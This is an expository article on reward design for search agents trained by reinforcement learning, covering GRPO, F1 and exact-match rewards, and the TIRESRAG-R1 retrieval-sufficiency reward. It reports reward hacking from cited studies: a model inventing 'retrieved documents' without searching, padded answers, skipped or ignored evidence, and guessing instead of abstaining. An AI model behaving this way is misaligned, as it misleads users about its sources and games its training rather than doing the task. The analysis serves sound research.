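# Retrieval-sufficiency rewards and reward hacking in search agents trained by reinforcement learning

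## How search agents are trained with reinforcement learning

A search agent is a language model that can issue search queries, read the documents they return and then answer a question. Developers build search agents because a language model without search relies on what it retained from earlier training, which can be outdated or wrong. Much of the training uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same question several times, a program gives each attempt a numerical score (the reward), and an update to the model's weights makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Developers don't have to write example searches for the model to copy, because a question, a reference answer and a reliable scoring rule are enough, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in their survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*.

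The usual reward depends only on the final answer, which a model can sometimes get right without opening a document. Some researchers suspect that training with this reward leads the model to neglect its sources. One proposed remedy is a retrieval-sufficiency reward, which the model receives when a judge finds that its attempt contains enough information to derive the reference answer.

### One attempt, step by step

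A rollout is one complete attempt at a question, including the reasoning, searches, returned documents and answer. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the question is when the last king from Britain's House of Hanover died. The model first writes a short plan to find out who the king was and then when he died. It then writes the query "last king from Britain's House of Hanover" between two markers that separate it from the reasoning. Generation pauses at the closing marker, and software outside the model passes the query to a retriever, a program that finds the best-matching passages in a large collection (here 29 million hundred-word pieces of Wikipedia). The software inserts those passages into the running text, and the model continues from there. It writes that the king was William IV, issues a second query for the date of his death, receives more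 passages, and writes 20 June 1837 between the markers reserved for the answer.

Researchers call this a two-hop question, because the second lookup depends on the result of the first.

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same loop, with a cap on the number of actions. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts a sentence saying that the action was incorrect, and the model tries again. The prompt tells the model that it can call the search engine if it lacks some knowledge and can otherwise answer directly. Since the prompt doesn't require searching, any pressure to search has to come from the reward.

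Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from its weights without reading anything, and a closed-book answer is one given with search disabled or unused. A model can combine parametric knowledge with search results in one rollout. Song and colleagues gave the Hanover question to a second model, which they had trained by imitation on worked examples. That model falsely recalled that George III was the last Hanoverian king, searched only for the date of his death, and answered 29 January 1820. Counting searches would not have revealed the error, because the model made it before searching.

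### Scoring the answer

Two string comparisons do most of the scoring. Both were already standard when *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension dataset, used them, and there both ignore punctuation and articles. Exact match (EM) gives 1 if the answer is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. F1 measures word overlap:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{words in common}}{\text{words in the answer} + \text{words in the reference}}$$

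If the reference answer is "20 June 1837", the answer "June 1837" scores 0 on exact match, but its F1 is 2 × 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.8. The wrong answer "21 June 1837" still has an F1 of 2 × 2 / (3 + 3), or about 0.67. F1 gives partial credit when the phrasing differs from the reference, but it also rewards some wrong answers.

The choice between F1 and exact match as the reward can make a large difference. Song and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with each reward, then checked how often the reference answer appeared somewhere in the model's answer. The average over three test sets was 60.6% after training on F1 and 39.7% after training on exact match. Most of that gap came from two of the three sets, so the result may not hold for exact match in general.

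### From reward to update

A widely used way to turn rewards into updates is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics. The model produces a group of G rollouts for one question, with rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of rollout i is its reward relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

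Suppose five rollouts earn F1 rewards of 1, 0.8, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.36 and the standard deviation is about 0.45, so the advantages are +1.44, +0.99, −0.81, −0.81 and −0.81. A positive advantage raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in that rollout, and a negative advantage lowers it. A clipping rule limits how much each update can gain by changing a token's probability.

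The standard deviation in these figures is calculated with the group size as the divisor, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) specifies. Using one less than the group size would change +1.44 to +1.29. *OR Else* (2026) lists the choice of divisor, the group size and the diversity of the rewards among the factors that affect the estimate.

A rollout's advantage depends only on how its reward compares with the others in its group. He, Gutiérrez Basulto and Pan (2025) point out in *From Sufficiency to Reflection* that rewards of 0.8, 0.85, 0.9, 0.95 and 1.0 produce the same advantages as 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, although the first group has nearly solved the question and the second has almost completely failed. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. The normalization also gives rare successes large advantages, as *Reinforcement Learning from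 Human Feedback* (2025) describes. With a 0-or-1 reward, a single correct rollout among sixteen has an advantage of about +3.9, while each of eight correct rollouts among sixteen has +1.

GRPO also applies a single advantage to the whole rollout, so a well-chosen search that precedes a wrong answer receives the same penalty as the answer. In *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) estimated how often this happens. They counted a penalized search step as probably correct if all the documents it returned also appeared in rollouts that answered correctly. For a 7-billion-parameter model, 44% of penalized steps met this standard. The standard is indirect, since a search can return a useful document by luck, but the problem doesn't look rare.

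Unlike in ordinary text generation, part of each search rollout is text the model did not write. Both Song and colleagues and Jin and colleagues mask the retrieved passages, leaving those tokens out of the loss, the quantity from which the training program computes the update. Without the mask, a correct answer would make the model more likely to write out the Wikipedia passages that preceded it, which has nothing to do with learning to search. The mask affects only the update, so the model still reads the passages and conditions its next words on them. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, masking raised average exact match over seven test sets from 34.3% to 43.1%.

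### Two recipes from March 2025

Search-R1 and R1-Searcher appeared in the same month and differ mainly in what they reward. Later papers use both as baselines. A third recipe from that month, *ReSearch* (2025), also used GRPO without supervised reasoning steps.

Search-R1 rewards only exact-match answers. Jin and colleagues judged a format reward unnecessary because the trained model already followed the required structure. By default they trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method in which a second network estimates the expected reward, and they also tested GRPO. The model learned faster with GRPO, but its reward collapsed after many steps. In the run where they tracked searching, on a 7-billion-parameter base model, the number of valid searches rose during training even though searching was not rewarded.

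R1-Searcher splits training into two stages. The first uses 350 questions and ignores whether the answer is correct. A rollout receives 0.5 if it contains at least one search and another 0.5 if its format is correct. Further searches add nothing, and the quality of the queries doesn't affect the reward, so this stage teaches the model little beyond how to operate the search tool. The second stage uses 8,148 harder questions and no longer rewards searching. The reward is the F1 score of the answer, minus 2 if there is a format error. The training method is Reinforce++, which is related to GRPO but compares each rollout with the whole training batch instead of with its own group.

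Song and colleagues give a practical reason for the first stage. When they left it out with a Llama model, the model answered directly without retrieving anything. They mention this in a single line, in a list of training problems.

### Rewards with several terms

Later designs often score several things at once and add up the results. He and colleagues use

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + a_t\,(0.6\,R_{\text{thinking}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{sufficiency}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{reflection}})$$

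The answer term is F1. The thinking term is a judge model's grade for the quality of the reasoning, between 0 and 1. The sufficiency term is the retrieval-sufficiency reward, either 0 or 1. The reflection term is +1 when the model revises a wrong answer into a right one, −1 when it revises a right answer into a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. The factor aₜ stays close to 1 for most of training, drops to 0.5 when training is 90% complete, and keeps falling.

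The weights determine how far credit for reasoning and evidence can make up for a wrong answer. Early in training, a rollout with an entirely wrong answer but perfect marks for reasoning and evidence can still score 0.9, more than the 0.8 for a rollout that answers "June 1837" and gets no credit on the other terms. He et al. introduced the falling factor because they saw the danger that the model would fit the extra terms and neglect accuracy.

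Reward terms can also be multiplied together. Wu and colleagues multiply F1 by a format score of 0 or 1, so an answer in the wrong format gets a reward of 0, however accurate it is.

### The test sets

Five collections of questions recur throughout this literature.

- *Natural Questions*, by Redfield, Epstein and colleagues (2019), consists of real anonymized Google queries, with answers that annotators marked on Wikipedia pages. It is the single-hop set of the five.
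- *HotpotQA*, by Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), has 113,000 questions that require reasoning over more than one supporting document.
- 2WikiMultiHopQA comes from *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) and uses templates and logical rules over the Wikidata database to generate multi-hop questions.
- *MuSiQue*, by Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), chains two to four simple questions so that each step needs the previous answer. *ConRAG* (2026) gives the example "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?"
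- Bamboogle is a set of 125 handwritten two-hop questions. According to *Semi-Structured Chain-of-Thought* (2023), they rest on Wikipedia but a direct Google search does not answer them.

Jin and colleagues' results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 give an idea of how much of this a model can answer from memory. The middle column shows results for a model they trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine.

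| Test set | Closed-book, no extra training | Closed-book, after reinforcement learning | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 13.4 | 29.7 | 48.0 |
| HotpotQA | 18.3 | 24.2 | 43.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 25.0 | 27.3 | 38.2 |
| MuSiQue | 3.1 | 8.3 | 19.6 |
| Bamboogle | 12.0 | 29.6 | 43.2 |

*Exact match, in percent. The first column uses the instruction-tuned version of the model, the other two the base version.*

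Search helps on every set here. Closed-book models still answer a fair number of questions correctly, and more after training. The relatively high closed-book score on 2WikiMultiHopQA may be partly due to its comparison questions, where the model picks one of two named films or people and a guess is right half the time. With the 3-billion-parameter base model, the advantage of search is much less reliable. On Bamboogle, the search agent scored 8.8% (11 questions) and the closed-book model scored 22.4% (28 questions).

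Li and colleagues recommend training on questions that need several documents or recent information and that the model cannot answer from memory alone. The table suggests that the standard sets only partly meet these conditions.

### Reward hacking and ablation

Reward hacking means earning a high reward through shortcuts that satisfy a task's formal requirements but violate its intended objective (*Hack-Verifiable Environments*, 2026). *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It separates the true reward from the proxy that training optimizes, and calls the proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Very few proxies meet this condition, because across all randomized policies, a pair of reward functions can meet it only if one of them is constant.

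Song and colleagues observed some clear cases of reward hacking. One model wrote its own "retrieved documents" without issuing a query. When they rewarded any answer that contained the reference answer, the model often produced long answers padded with irrelevant material. Skipping the search is harder to classify. A correct answer from memory is a success if the designer wanted only correct answers, but it is a hack if the designer wanted answers based on documents and used the answer score as a proxy for that.

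To find out what one part of a reward contributes, researchers run an ablation, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as a controlled experiment that isolates one component while holding the rest fixed. In a reward-component ablation, they retrain the model without one term and compare it with the full method. *What Broke & Why* (2026) distinguishes these knockouts from changes to the form of the reward, such as replacing a product with a plain sum. Holding the rest fixed is difficult under GRPO because it computes the advantage by dividing by the spread of the total reward, so removing one term also changes how much the remaining terms affect training.

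An ablation shows the effect of removing a reward term only on the outcomes researchers measured. If they recorded only accuracy, they can tell that it fell without the term, but not whether the model searched less or searched as much as before and ignored the retrieved results. To find out, they would have to count the searches and test whether the model's answers depend on what it retrieved.

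## Why rewarding only the answer can favour skipping the documents

An answer reward depends only on the final answer, so it encourages an agent to search only if searching makes a correct answer more likely. For a given question, let p_s be the probability that the current model answers correctly after searching, and p_c the probability that it answers correctly without searching (closed-book). If the reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, these probabilities are also the expected rewards of the two strategies.

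If a fraction q of the rollouts search, the average reward is q·p_s + (1 − q)·p_c. The expected difference between a searching rollout and this average is

$$p_s - \left[q\,p_s + (1-q)\,p_c\right] = (1-q)(p_s - p_c)$$

For a direct rollout, meaning one that answers without searching, the difference is −q(p_s − p_c). Training therefore favours searching where p_s exceeds p_c and direct answering where p_c is higher. If the two are equal, the reward favours neither, however long the search takes. (Some designs subtract a cost for each search, and p_s then has to exceed p_c by at least that cost.)

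Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *SearchHorizonBench*, ran the same model repeatedly with and without permission to search. On 1,632 multi-hop questions, search raised the success rate by 5.7 percentage points on average, but the standard deviation of the gain across questions was 21.4 points. Search would produce almost the same figures if it added 86 points on one question in fifteen and nothing on the rest. GRPO compares rollouts within a question, so it can favour searching on some questions and skipping the search on others. But all questions update the same weights, so a habit of skipping that is rewarded on easy questions can carry over to hard ones.

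### One group of five rollouts

Suppose the model produces five rollouts for one question, with exact match as the reward. One answers directly and is correct. The other four search, and two of them are correct. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +0.82 and each wrong one −1.22. The direct rollout gets +0.82. The four searching rollouts average

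$$\frac{0.82 + 0.82 - 1.22 - 1.22}{4} = -0.20$$

The update makes direct answering more likely and, on balance, searching less likely. This happens even if the documents were essential to the two correct searching rollouts and the direct rollout was a lucky guess.

One group is a small sample, though. If the direct answer had been wrong, its advantage would have been −0.82 and the searching rollouts would have averaged +0.20. If p_c is 0.3, the direct answer is wrong in 70% of such groups, so over many groups training favours searching. The break-even point is p_c = 0.5, the success rate of the four searching rollouts.

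Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, looked for this pattern in real GRPO training. Their models could run Python code, search the web or zoom into an image, and produced eight rollouts per question. At the start of training, about 27% of rollouts used a tool, and the share stayed between 20% and 35%. On about 40% of the questions where the model tried a tool, every tool-using rollout failed. The figure for tool-free rollouts was about 25%. Tool calls get a negative advantage when only tool-free rollouts succeed, and zero advantage when every rollout fails.

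Some of that gap may come from the unequal number of rollouts being compared. Only about two in eight used a tool, and two rollouts are more likely to both fail than six are to all fail, even with equal success rates. These runs show a weak signal for using tools, but tool use held steady.

### Adding a sufficiency term

Now add a retrieval-sufficiency reward of weight w, and let s be the fraction of searching rollouts that a judge finds sufficient. If direct rollouts never receive this reward, training favours searching when

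$$p_s + w\,s > p_c$$

With He and colleagues' weight of 0.3 and s = 0.5, searching earns more reward unless it lowers accuracy by more than 15 percentage points. This protects searching while the model is still bad at it, but also favours searching on questions the model answers better without it. A lenient judge might give the sufficiency reward to a direct rollout for facts the model recalled and wrote into its reasoning, which would reduce searching's advantage.

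In the group of five, suppose that both correct searching rollouts and one of the wrong ones gathered enough evidence. With w = 0.3, the direct rollout's reward is 1 and the searching rollouts' rewards are 1.3, 1.3, 0.3 and 0. The direct rollout's advantage falls from +0.82 to +0.41, and the searching average rises from −0.20 to −0.10. The sufficiency reward halves the incentive to skip searching in this group, but reversing it would take a weight above two-thirds.

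The size of the sufficiency reward's weight, w, stops mattering when all the answers in a group score the same. If five rollouts are all wrong and one of them found sufficient evidence, the rewards are w, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels w, so the advantages are +2 and four times −0.5, whether w is 0.3 or 0.01. *Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma et al., 2026) proves a related result for its own added reward term. The cancellation can help the model learn which searches find evidence on questions it cannot yet answer, but it also means that a small weight doesn't keep the term's influence small in every group.

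### Why searching can fail at first

p_s describes the current model, not the document collection. The collection can contain the answer to every question while p_s stays near zero, because the model has to write a usable query, format the call correctly, read the results and finish within its limits.

Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters and recorded how its first rollouts failed. Between 62% and 68% hit the cap of 8,192 tokens, and 72–75% ended without a valid answer and so scored zero, whatever their documents contained. The model was making about 6.5 searches per question at this stage, so it was searching often but usually not finishing.

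Training can also fail because of formatting. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) traces sudden drops in reward in a 1.5-billion-parameter model to garbled markers around its tool calls. The model kept much of its underlying ability to use tools, but its calls no longer worked. Practice on worked examples before reinforcement learning made training smoother. The first stage of R1-Searcher, which rewards searching and correct format regardless of the answer, plausibly helps for the same reason, by raising p_s before the answer reward makes the difference between p_s and p_c matter.

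Some of these faults persist after training. In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained agents with exact match as the only reward. They then classed a rollout as deficient if it contained no search, a repeated query or an invalid search. For a 3-billion-parameter model, 19.8% of deficient rollouts ended in a correct answer, compared with 52.0% of the others. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of bad searching, because harder questions may cause both bad searches and wrong answers.

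Even a model that searches well can do worse with search than without it if the index lacks the evidence. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes a test that removed every document supporting the correct answer from the index and left the misleading ones in. Every model then scored lower with search than without it, because unhelpful results led the models away from answers they could otherwise have given.

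However, p_c is often low too. Cheng and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter model answered 14% of a held-out sample of Natural Questions correctly without retrieval, so even a model that searches poorly could do better. In Jin and colleagues' tracked run, searching increased under an answer reward alone, but *MultiAgent-OPD* reports a run in which recorded searching fell to zero. The outcome depends largely on whether p_s overtakes p_c while the model still searches often enough to benefit. If only 2% of rollouts include a search and each group has five rollouts, about 90% of groups contain no search, so they provide no comparison between searching and not searching. Searching can therefore stay rare even after the cause of its early disadvantage has gone.

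### Three ways to neglect the documents

An agent can skip the documents by never searching, and it still earns the full answer reward if it answers correctly from memory or by luck. It earns no retrieval-sufficiency reward, as long as the judge ignores facts the agent recalled.

An agent can also search, ignore the results and answer from memory. This can earn both the answer reward and the sufficiency reward if the answer is correct and the rollout contains enough information to derive it. Cheng and colleagues point out that an answer reward gives the same credit to a direct answer, an answer based on evidence and an answer recalled after a needless search. Telling the last two apart requires a test of whether the answer relies on the evidence, such as deleting the documents and checking whether the answer changes.

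The agent can also stop searching before it has all the evidence. On a two-hop question, it might look up the first fact and guess the second. A correct guess earns the full answer reward, but an accurate judge would withhold the sufficiency reward.

Counting searches detects only agents that never search. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) uses human relevance judgments to separate cases where the agent never found the necessary evidence from cases where it found the evidence but didn't use it correctly. Accuracy correlated more closely with the amount of relevant evidence retrieved than with the number of searches.

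Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, show how an agent can benefit from stopping early. They took a Wikipedia collection and added short passages that stated an answer without any support, leaving the original evidence in place. With eight such passages per question, Search-R1's average number of searches fell from 2.49 to about 1.9, whether the stated answer was true or false. Across the four agents they tested, eight true passages raised accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57%, while eight false ones lowered it to 5–9%. An agent that stops at the first passage stating an answer does well as long as such passages are usually right, and stopping there seldom lowers its reward on the standard training collections. The agents were much less likely to adopt the false answer when they retrieved the original evidence.

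### What a guess earns

Under an exact-match reward, a guess that is right with probability p has an expected reward of p. Declining to answer earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing is better than declining whenever the guess has any chance of being right, with or without documents.

Yang, Zeng and Li make the comparison explicit by subtracting λ for a wrong answer. If the agent has retrieved the evidence and the question is answerable, a correct answer earns 1 and an abstention 0, so answering is worthwhile when

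$$p - (1-p)\lambda > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 1, the agent should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With λ = 0.1, the value used in training, the threshold is about 9%. An exact-match reward corresponds to λ = 0, so its threshold is zero.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the Search-R1 recipe and tested it on questions whose supporting evidence they had deleted. The prompt allowed abstention. The model abstained on 47% of these questions before training, but on only 3–14% across three runs within 100 training steps. This is strong evidence that exact-match training removes abstention. However, the abstention it removed was only weakly related to whether evidence was missing, since the models they tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often without the evidence than with it.

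When a failed group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the wrong-answer penalty λ, just as it cancels w above. With λ = 0.1, standard GRPO drove abstention on answerable questions to 61–79% within 50 steps, so Yang, Zeng and Li dropped the division. The penalty alone also doesn't make searching more attractive. If direct and searching rollouts all end in an answer, it multiplies the difference between p_s and p_c by 1 + λ, which leaves the sign unchanged. It does give the model a reason to abstain when neither memory nor search has produced a good answer.

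F1 changes the value of a guess in another way, by paying for near misses. Jayadas and colleagues compared exact match, plain F1 and a version of F1 with a floor, which gives 0.1 to a correctly formatted rollout whose answer shares no words with the reference. If the reference is "20 June 1837", the rewards are:

| Final answer | Exact match | F1 | F1 with floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 1837 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
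| June 1837 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 21 June 1837 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 29 January 1820 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*The last column assumes that every rollout with an answer is correctly formatted.*

A partly remembered date can therefore earn most of the reward without a search. But imperfect answers based on documents also get partial credit, so F1 favours skipping the search only if it raises the average reward for direct answers above that for answers based on a search.

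In Jayadas and colleagues' experiment, neither the plain F1 reward nor the exact-match reward led the model to stop searching. They trained the 0.8-billion-parameter model on MuSiQue three times with each reward. In the longest runs, searches per question fell from 6.6 to 3.4 with plain F1 and barely changed with the exact-match reward, from 6.5 to 6.2. The best checkpoints from each run up to step 180 averaged 30.7% exact match over seven test sets with the floor, 30.5% with plain F1 and 27.1% with the exact-match reward, up from 9.2% before training. The exact-match reward came last in all three repetitions.

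The exact-match models did worse mostly because they failed to finish more often. On multi-hop questions they left 22.8% of rollouts without a usable answer, compared with 12.7% for plain F1 and 5.0% with the floor. Among completed rollouts with two searches, they were slightly more accurate than the others. Jayadas and colleagues suspect that exact match gives most rollouts in a group the same zero reward, which leaves the model little to learn from, but they did not record the spread of rewards within groups. The floor did reward wrong answers, and in one set of runs it produced the highest reward and the lowest rate of exact matches during training. The ranking is suggestive at best, because the study used three repetitions and chose checkpoints on the test questions.

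Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, found the reverse ranking with a 7-billion-parameter model. Rewarding exact match gave an average accuracy of 42.2%, compared with 39.1% for plain F1, because the F1 model increasingly gave no answer. A missing answer and a completely wrong one both earned zero, so once answers became rare, the reward did little to bring them back. Subtracting 0.1 for a missing answer and 0.1 for a missing search raised the F1 result to 42.9%, but Xu and colleagues added both penalties at once, so it is unclear how much the search penalty contributed. Jayadas and colleagues' models kept answering under plain F1 without either penalty, so it is also unclear what triggers the collapse.

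## The sufficiency reward and what happened when it was removed

He and colleagues designed their retrieval-sufficiency reward after studying how a search agent trained on the answer alone went wrong. Their method, TIRESRAG-R1, rewards the agent for gathering enough evidence, reasoning well and correcting wrong answers. When they retrained the agent without the sufficiency reward, accuracy fell further than when they removed either of the other two, and they suggested reward hacking as the cause. The drop is large and probably real, but the explanation is much less well supported because other results in the same study fit it badly.

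### Errors of an agent rewarded only for its answers

In the preliminary study, He and colleagues trained the agent, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (3 billion parameters), with GRPO for one pass over 8,148 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. They then tested it on 500 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA and 500 from MuSiQue, which was not in the training data.

For each test question, they gave GPT-4o the agent's reasoning, the documents it had retrieved and the reference answer, and asked whether the reasoning and documents together were enough to derive that answer. They also recorded when the information became sufficient, and called a rollout "overthinking" if this happened before the last step and "underthinking" if it never happened.

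| Information in the rollout | 2Wiki, correct | 2Wiki, wrong | MuSiQue, correct | MuSiQue, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient before the last step | 13 | 25 | 13 | 31 |
| Sufficient only at the last step | 232 | 89 | 80 | 96 |
| Never sufficient | 16 | 125 | 0 | 280 |
| Total | 261 | 239 | 93 | 407 |

*Number of test questions. 2Wiki is short for 2WikiMultiHopQA.*

An agent that answered mostly from memory should have many correct answers in the "never sufficient" row. This one had 16 out of 261 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and none out of 93 on MuSiQue. Some of the 16 may be lucky guesses on comparison questions with two possible answers.

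Insufficient information was much more common among the wrong answers, at 125 of 239 (52%) on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 280 of 407 (69%) on MuSiQue. But the agent had the information it needed for many of the wrong answers, 48% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 31% on MuSiQue, so He and colleagues decided to reward reasoning as well as evidence. (The paper's text swaps the 48% and 31%, and the revised version of 6 August 2025 still has the mistake.)

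They also sorted wrong answers by hand into five types. Two of these, which make up 52.3% of the cases, involve insufficient information. In the more common one, the agent mistakes an irrelevant search result for the thing it was looking for. For example, when asked where the founder of Leister Technologies was born, the agent searched for the founder, settled on Louis Leitz, who founded a different company, and answered Ingersheim. The reference answer is Wilhelmshaven. In the other type, the agent finds part of what it needs and stops.

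The agent did search in both published examples of these types. The problem He and colleagues set out to fix was an agent that stopped too early or accepted a bad match. The preliminary study shows no sign of an agent avoiding the search tool.

### How the judge decides that evidence is sufficient

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, devised the test that He and colleagues adapted. Joren's team wanted to know whether a language model with retrieved documents fails because the documents lack the answer or because the model misuses them. They define a question as having sufficient context if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the context.

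If the question is which country Ali lives in, the sentence "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes it sufficient.

Joren and colleagues deliberately left the correct answer out of this definition so that the test would also work on live questions, for which nobody has supplied an answer. A document that gives a false birthplace is therefore still sufficient context for a question about where someone was born. They contrast sufficiency with entailment, which asks whether one particular answer follows from the context. Context that entails an answer is sufficient, but context can be sufficient without entailing the reference answer.

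Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted with instructions and one worked example to apply the test automatically, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. Without the worked example, it agreed on 87%. A simpler method, which checked only whether the reference answer appeared in the context, matched the labels 81% of the time.

He et al. kept most of the prompt but added the reference answer. They found that without it, the judge was more likely to pass rollouts that lacked the necessary information. The reference answer is available during training anyway, because the answer reward requires it.

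The addition brings the test close to entailment, which suits a reward. One test question is where the father of John de Ferrers, 1st Baron Ferrers of Chartley, was buried. An agent trained with plain GRPO misidentified the father as a Roger Ferrers of Fiddington and answered Fiddington. Documents about the wrong man's grave might count as sufficient under the original definition, since they make some answer plausible. But they don't support the reference answer, Staffordshire, so an accurate judge given that answer would reject them.

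Under the prompt, the judge must break the problem into smaller questions, including any about hidden assumptions or arithmetic, and answer each from the supplied text alone. In the worked example, the question is in which year the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. According to the supplied text, the publisher was the British Railways Board, which existed from 1963 to 2001, so the text supports the answer 2001.

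During training, the judge was Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that could run on local hardware. The 93% agreement doesn't apply to this judge, because the model, the prompt and the text being judged are all different.

#### The agent's reasoning as evidence

The most important difference here is the text each judge receives. The judge in Joren et al. received only the question and the context, while the judge in He et al. also receives the agent's reasoning. In their discussion of related work, He et al. describe the reward as measuring whether the retrieved documents are sufficient, but in their formula and pseudocode the judge receives the reasoning and the documents together.

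Facts the agent wrote from memory might therefore pass as evidence. Suppose an agent answers the question about the last Hanoverian king without searching, and writes in its reasoning that William IV was the last and died on 20 June 1837. The text supplied to the judge then contains everything needed to infer the reference answer. The prompt includes a rule against the judge using its own memory, but none against it using what the agent remembered. This is an inference from the prompt's wording, and He and colleagues did not measure how often it happens.

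One of their own results is weak evidence that it does. Without search or extra training, the same 3-billion-parameter model gives the exact answer to 3.6% of the MuSiQue test questions. If the questions it can answer from memory were spread evenly across the test set, they would include about 10 of the 280 with insufficient information, yet the agent got none of the 280 right. Perhaps the agent did answer some questions from memory and the judge counted the recalled facts as sufficient. Well-known facts may also be easier to retrieve, so the questions the model could answer from memory were rarely among the 280.

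Using larger models and a judge that was given only the context, Joren and colleagues found far more correct answers without sufficient evidence. The best models of 2024 correctly answered 35–62% of the questions whose context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues attributed most of these correct answers to the models' prior knowledge, and fewer to yes-or-no questions, lucky readings of ambiguous questions and mistakes by the judge. So the counts of 16 and 0 shouldn't be taken as typical of search agents. A stronger model can answer more questions from prior knowledge, so an accurate sufficiency judge would withhold its reward from more of that model's correct answers.

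The judge may also sometimes be too strict. MuSiQue provides 20 passages for each question, which are meant to support the answer, yet Joren et al.'s judge found the context insufficient for 55.4% of the questions they sampled. He et al.'s judge found that their agent, which had to find its own passages, lacked sufficient information on 56%. The similarity is probably a coincidence because the judges were different, but the rates suggest that not all of the 280 cases were failures to search properly.

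### Four rewards and their weights

TIRESRAG-R1 starts with the F1 score of the answer and adds the thinking, sufficiency and reflection terms introduced earlier, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3. If the agent gives two answers, the last one counts.

Qwen3-8B also assigns the thinking grade, based on whether the reasoning is logical, uses the retrieved evidence correctly, avoids unsupported assumptions and is concise. Its prompt includes an instruction to ignore whether the final answer is correct.

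After its first answer, the agent gets one chance to search again and give a second answer. It receives the reflection reward only if the second answer corrects a wrong first one, so an agent that corrects itself gets 0.3 more than one that is right immediately.

The factor that shrinks all three added terms late in training has this form:

$$a_t = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(\dfrac{t-0.9\,T}{10}\right)}$$

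Here t is the current training step and T is the total number of steps. The 10 in the formula is a fixed number of steps, so the factor falls over a smaller share of a longer run. If each batch of 108 counts questions, one pass over 8,148 questions takes about 75 steps. The factor would still be 0.32 at the end of a run of that length, compared with about 0.02 at the end of a 400-step run. The pseudocode swaps t and T, which would make the factor start near zero and rise. He and colleagues describe a gradual shift towards accuracy, so they presumably used the formula above.

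The effect of the sufficiency term is easiest to see in rollouts that all end in a fully correct answer. The table below assumes that the factor is close to 1 and the agent gives only one answer. The thinking grades are made up for illustration.

| Correct rollout | Thinking grade | Full reward | Without the sufficiency term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched and found sufficient evidence | 0.8 | 1.78 | 1.48 |
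| Didn't search | 0.8 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| Didn't search, marked down for unsupported claims | 0.4 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Didn't search, but the judge accepted recalled facts | 0.8 | 1.78 | 1.48 |

The first rollout earns 0.30 more than the second with the sufficiency term, and the two are tied without it. A tie doesn't push the agent away from searching; direct answers would have to score better on the remaining terms to do that.

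In the third row, the reward still depends on more than the answer after the sufficiency term is removed, because the thinking judge scores correct use of retrieved evidence. A direct answer may lose points on that score, and in this example searching keeps an advantage of 0.24. In the last row, the sufficiency term is present but gives searching no advantage.

### Two other uses of the sufficiency score

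He and colleagues also used the judge's sufficiency scores in two later steps of the calculation. This complicates the ablation.

The first is a difficulty weight. After calculating the advantages for a question, they multiply them by a number that depends on the average sufficiency score of its five rollouts, R̄:

$$W = 0.4 + \frac{1.1}{1+\exp\left[10\,(\bar{R}-0.75)\right]}$$

W is 1.50 if none of the five rollouts gathers enough evidence, 1.30 if three do, and 0.48 if all five do. Questions for which the agent easily finds the evidence therefore count about a third as much as those for which it never does.

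The second is a consistency penalty, meant to discourage rollouts in which good reasoning accompanies a bad answer. Let Aˢ, Aᵀ and Aᴬ be a rollout's sufficiency, thinking and answer scores relative to its group. When the product of all three is negative, the method subtracts the following from the advantage:

$$A^P = -0.1 \times A^T \times A^T \times A^A$$

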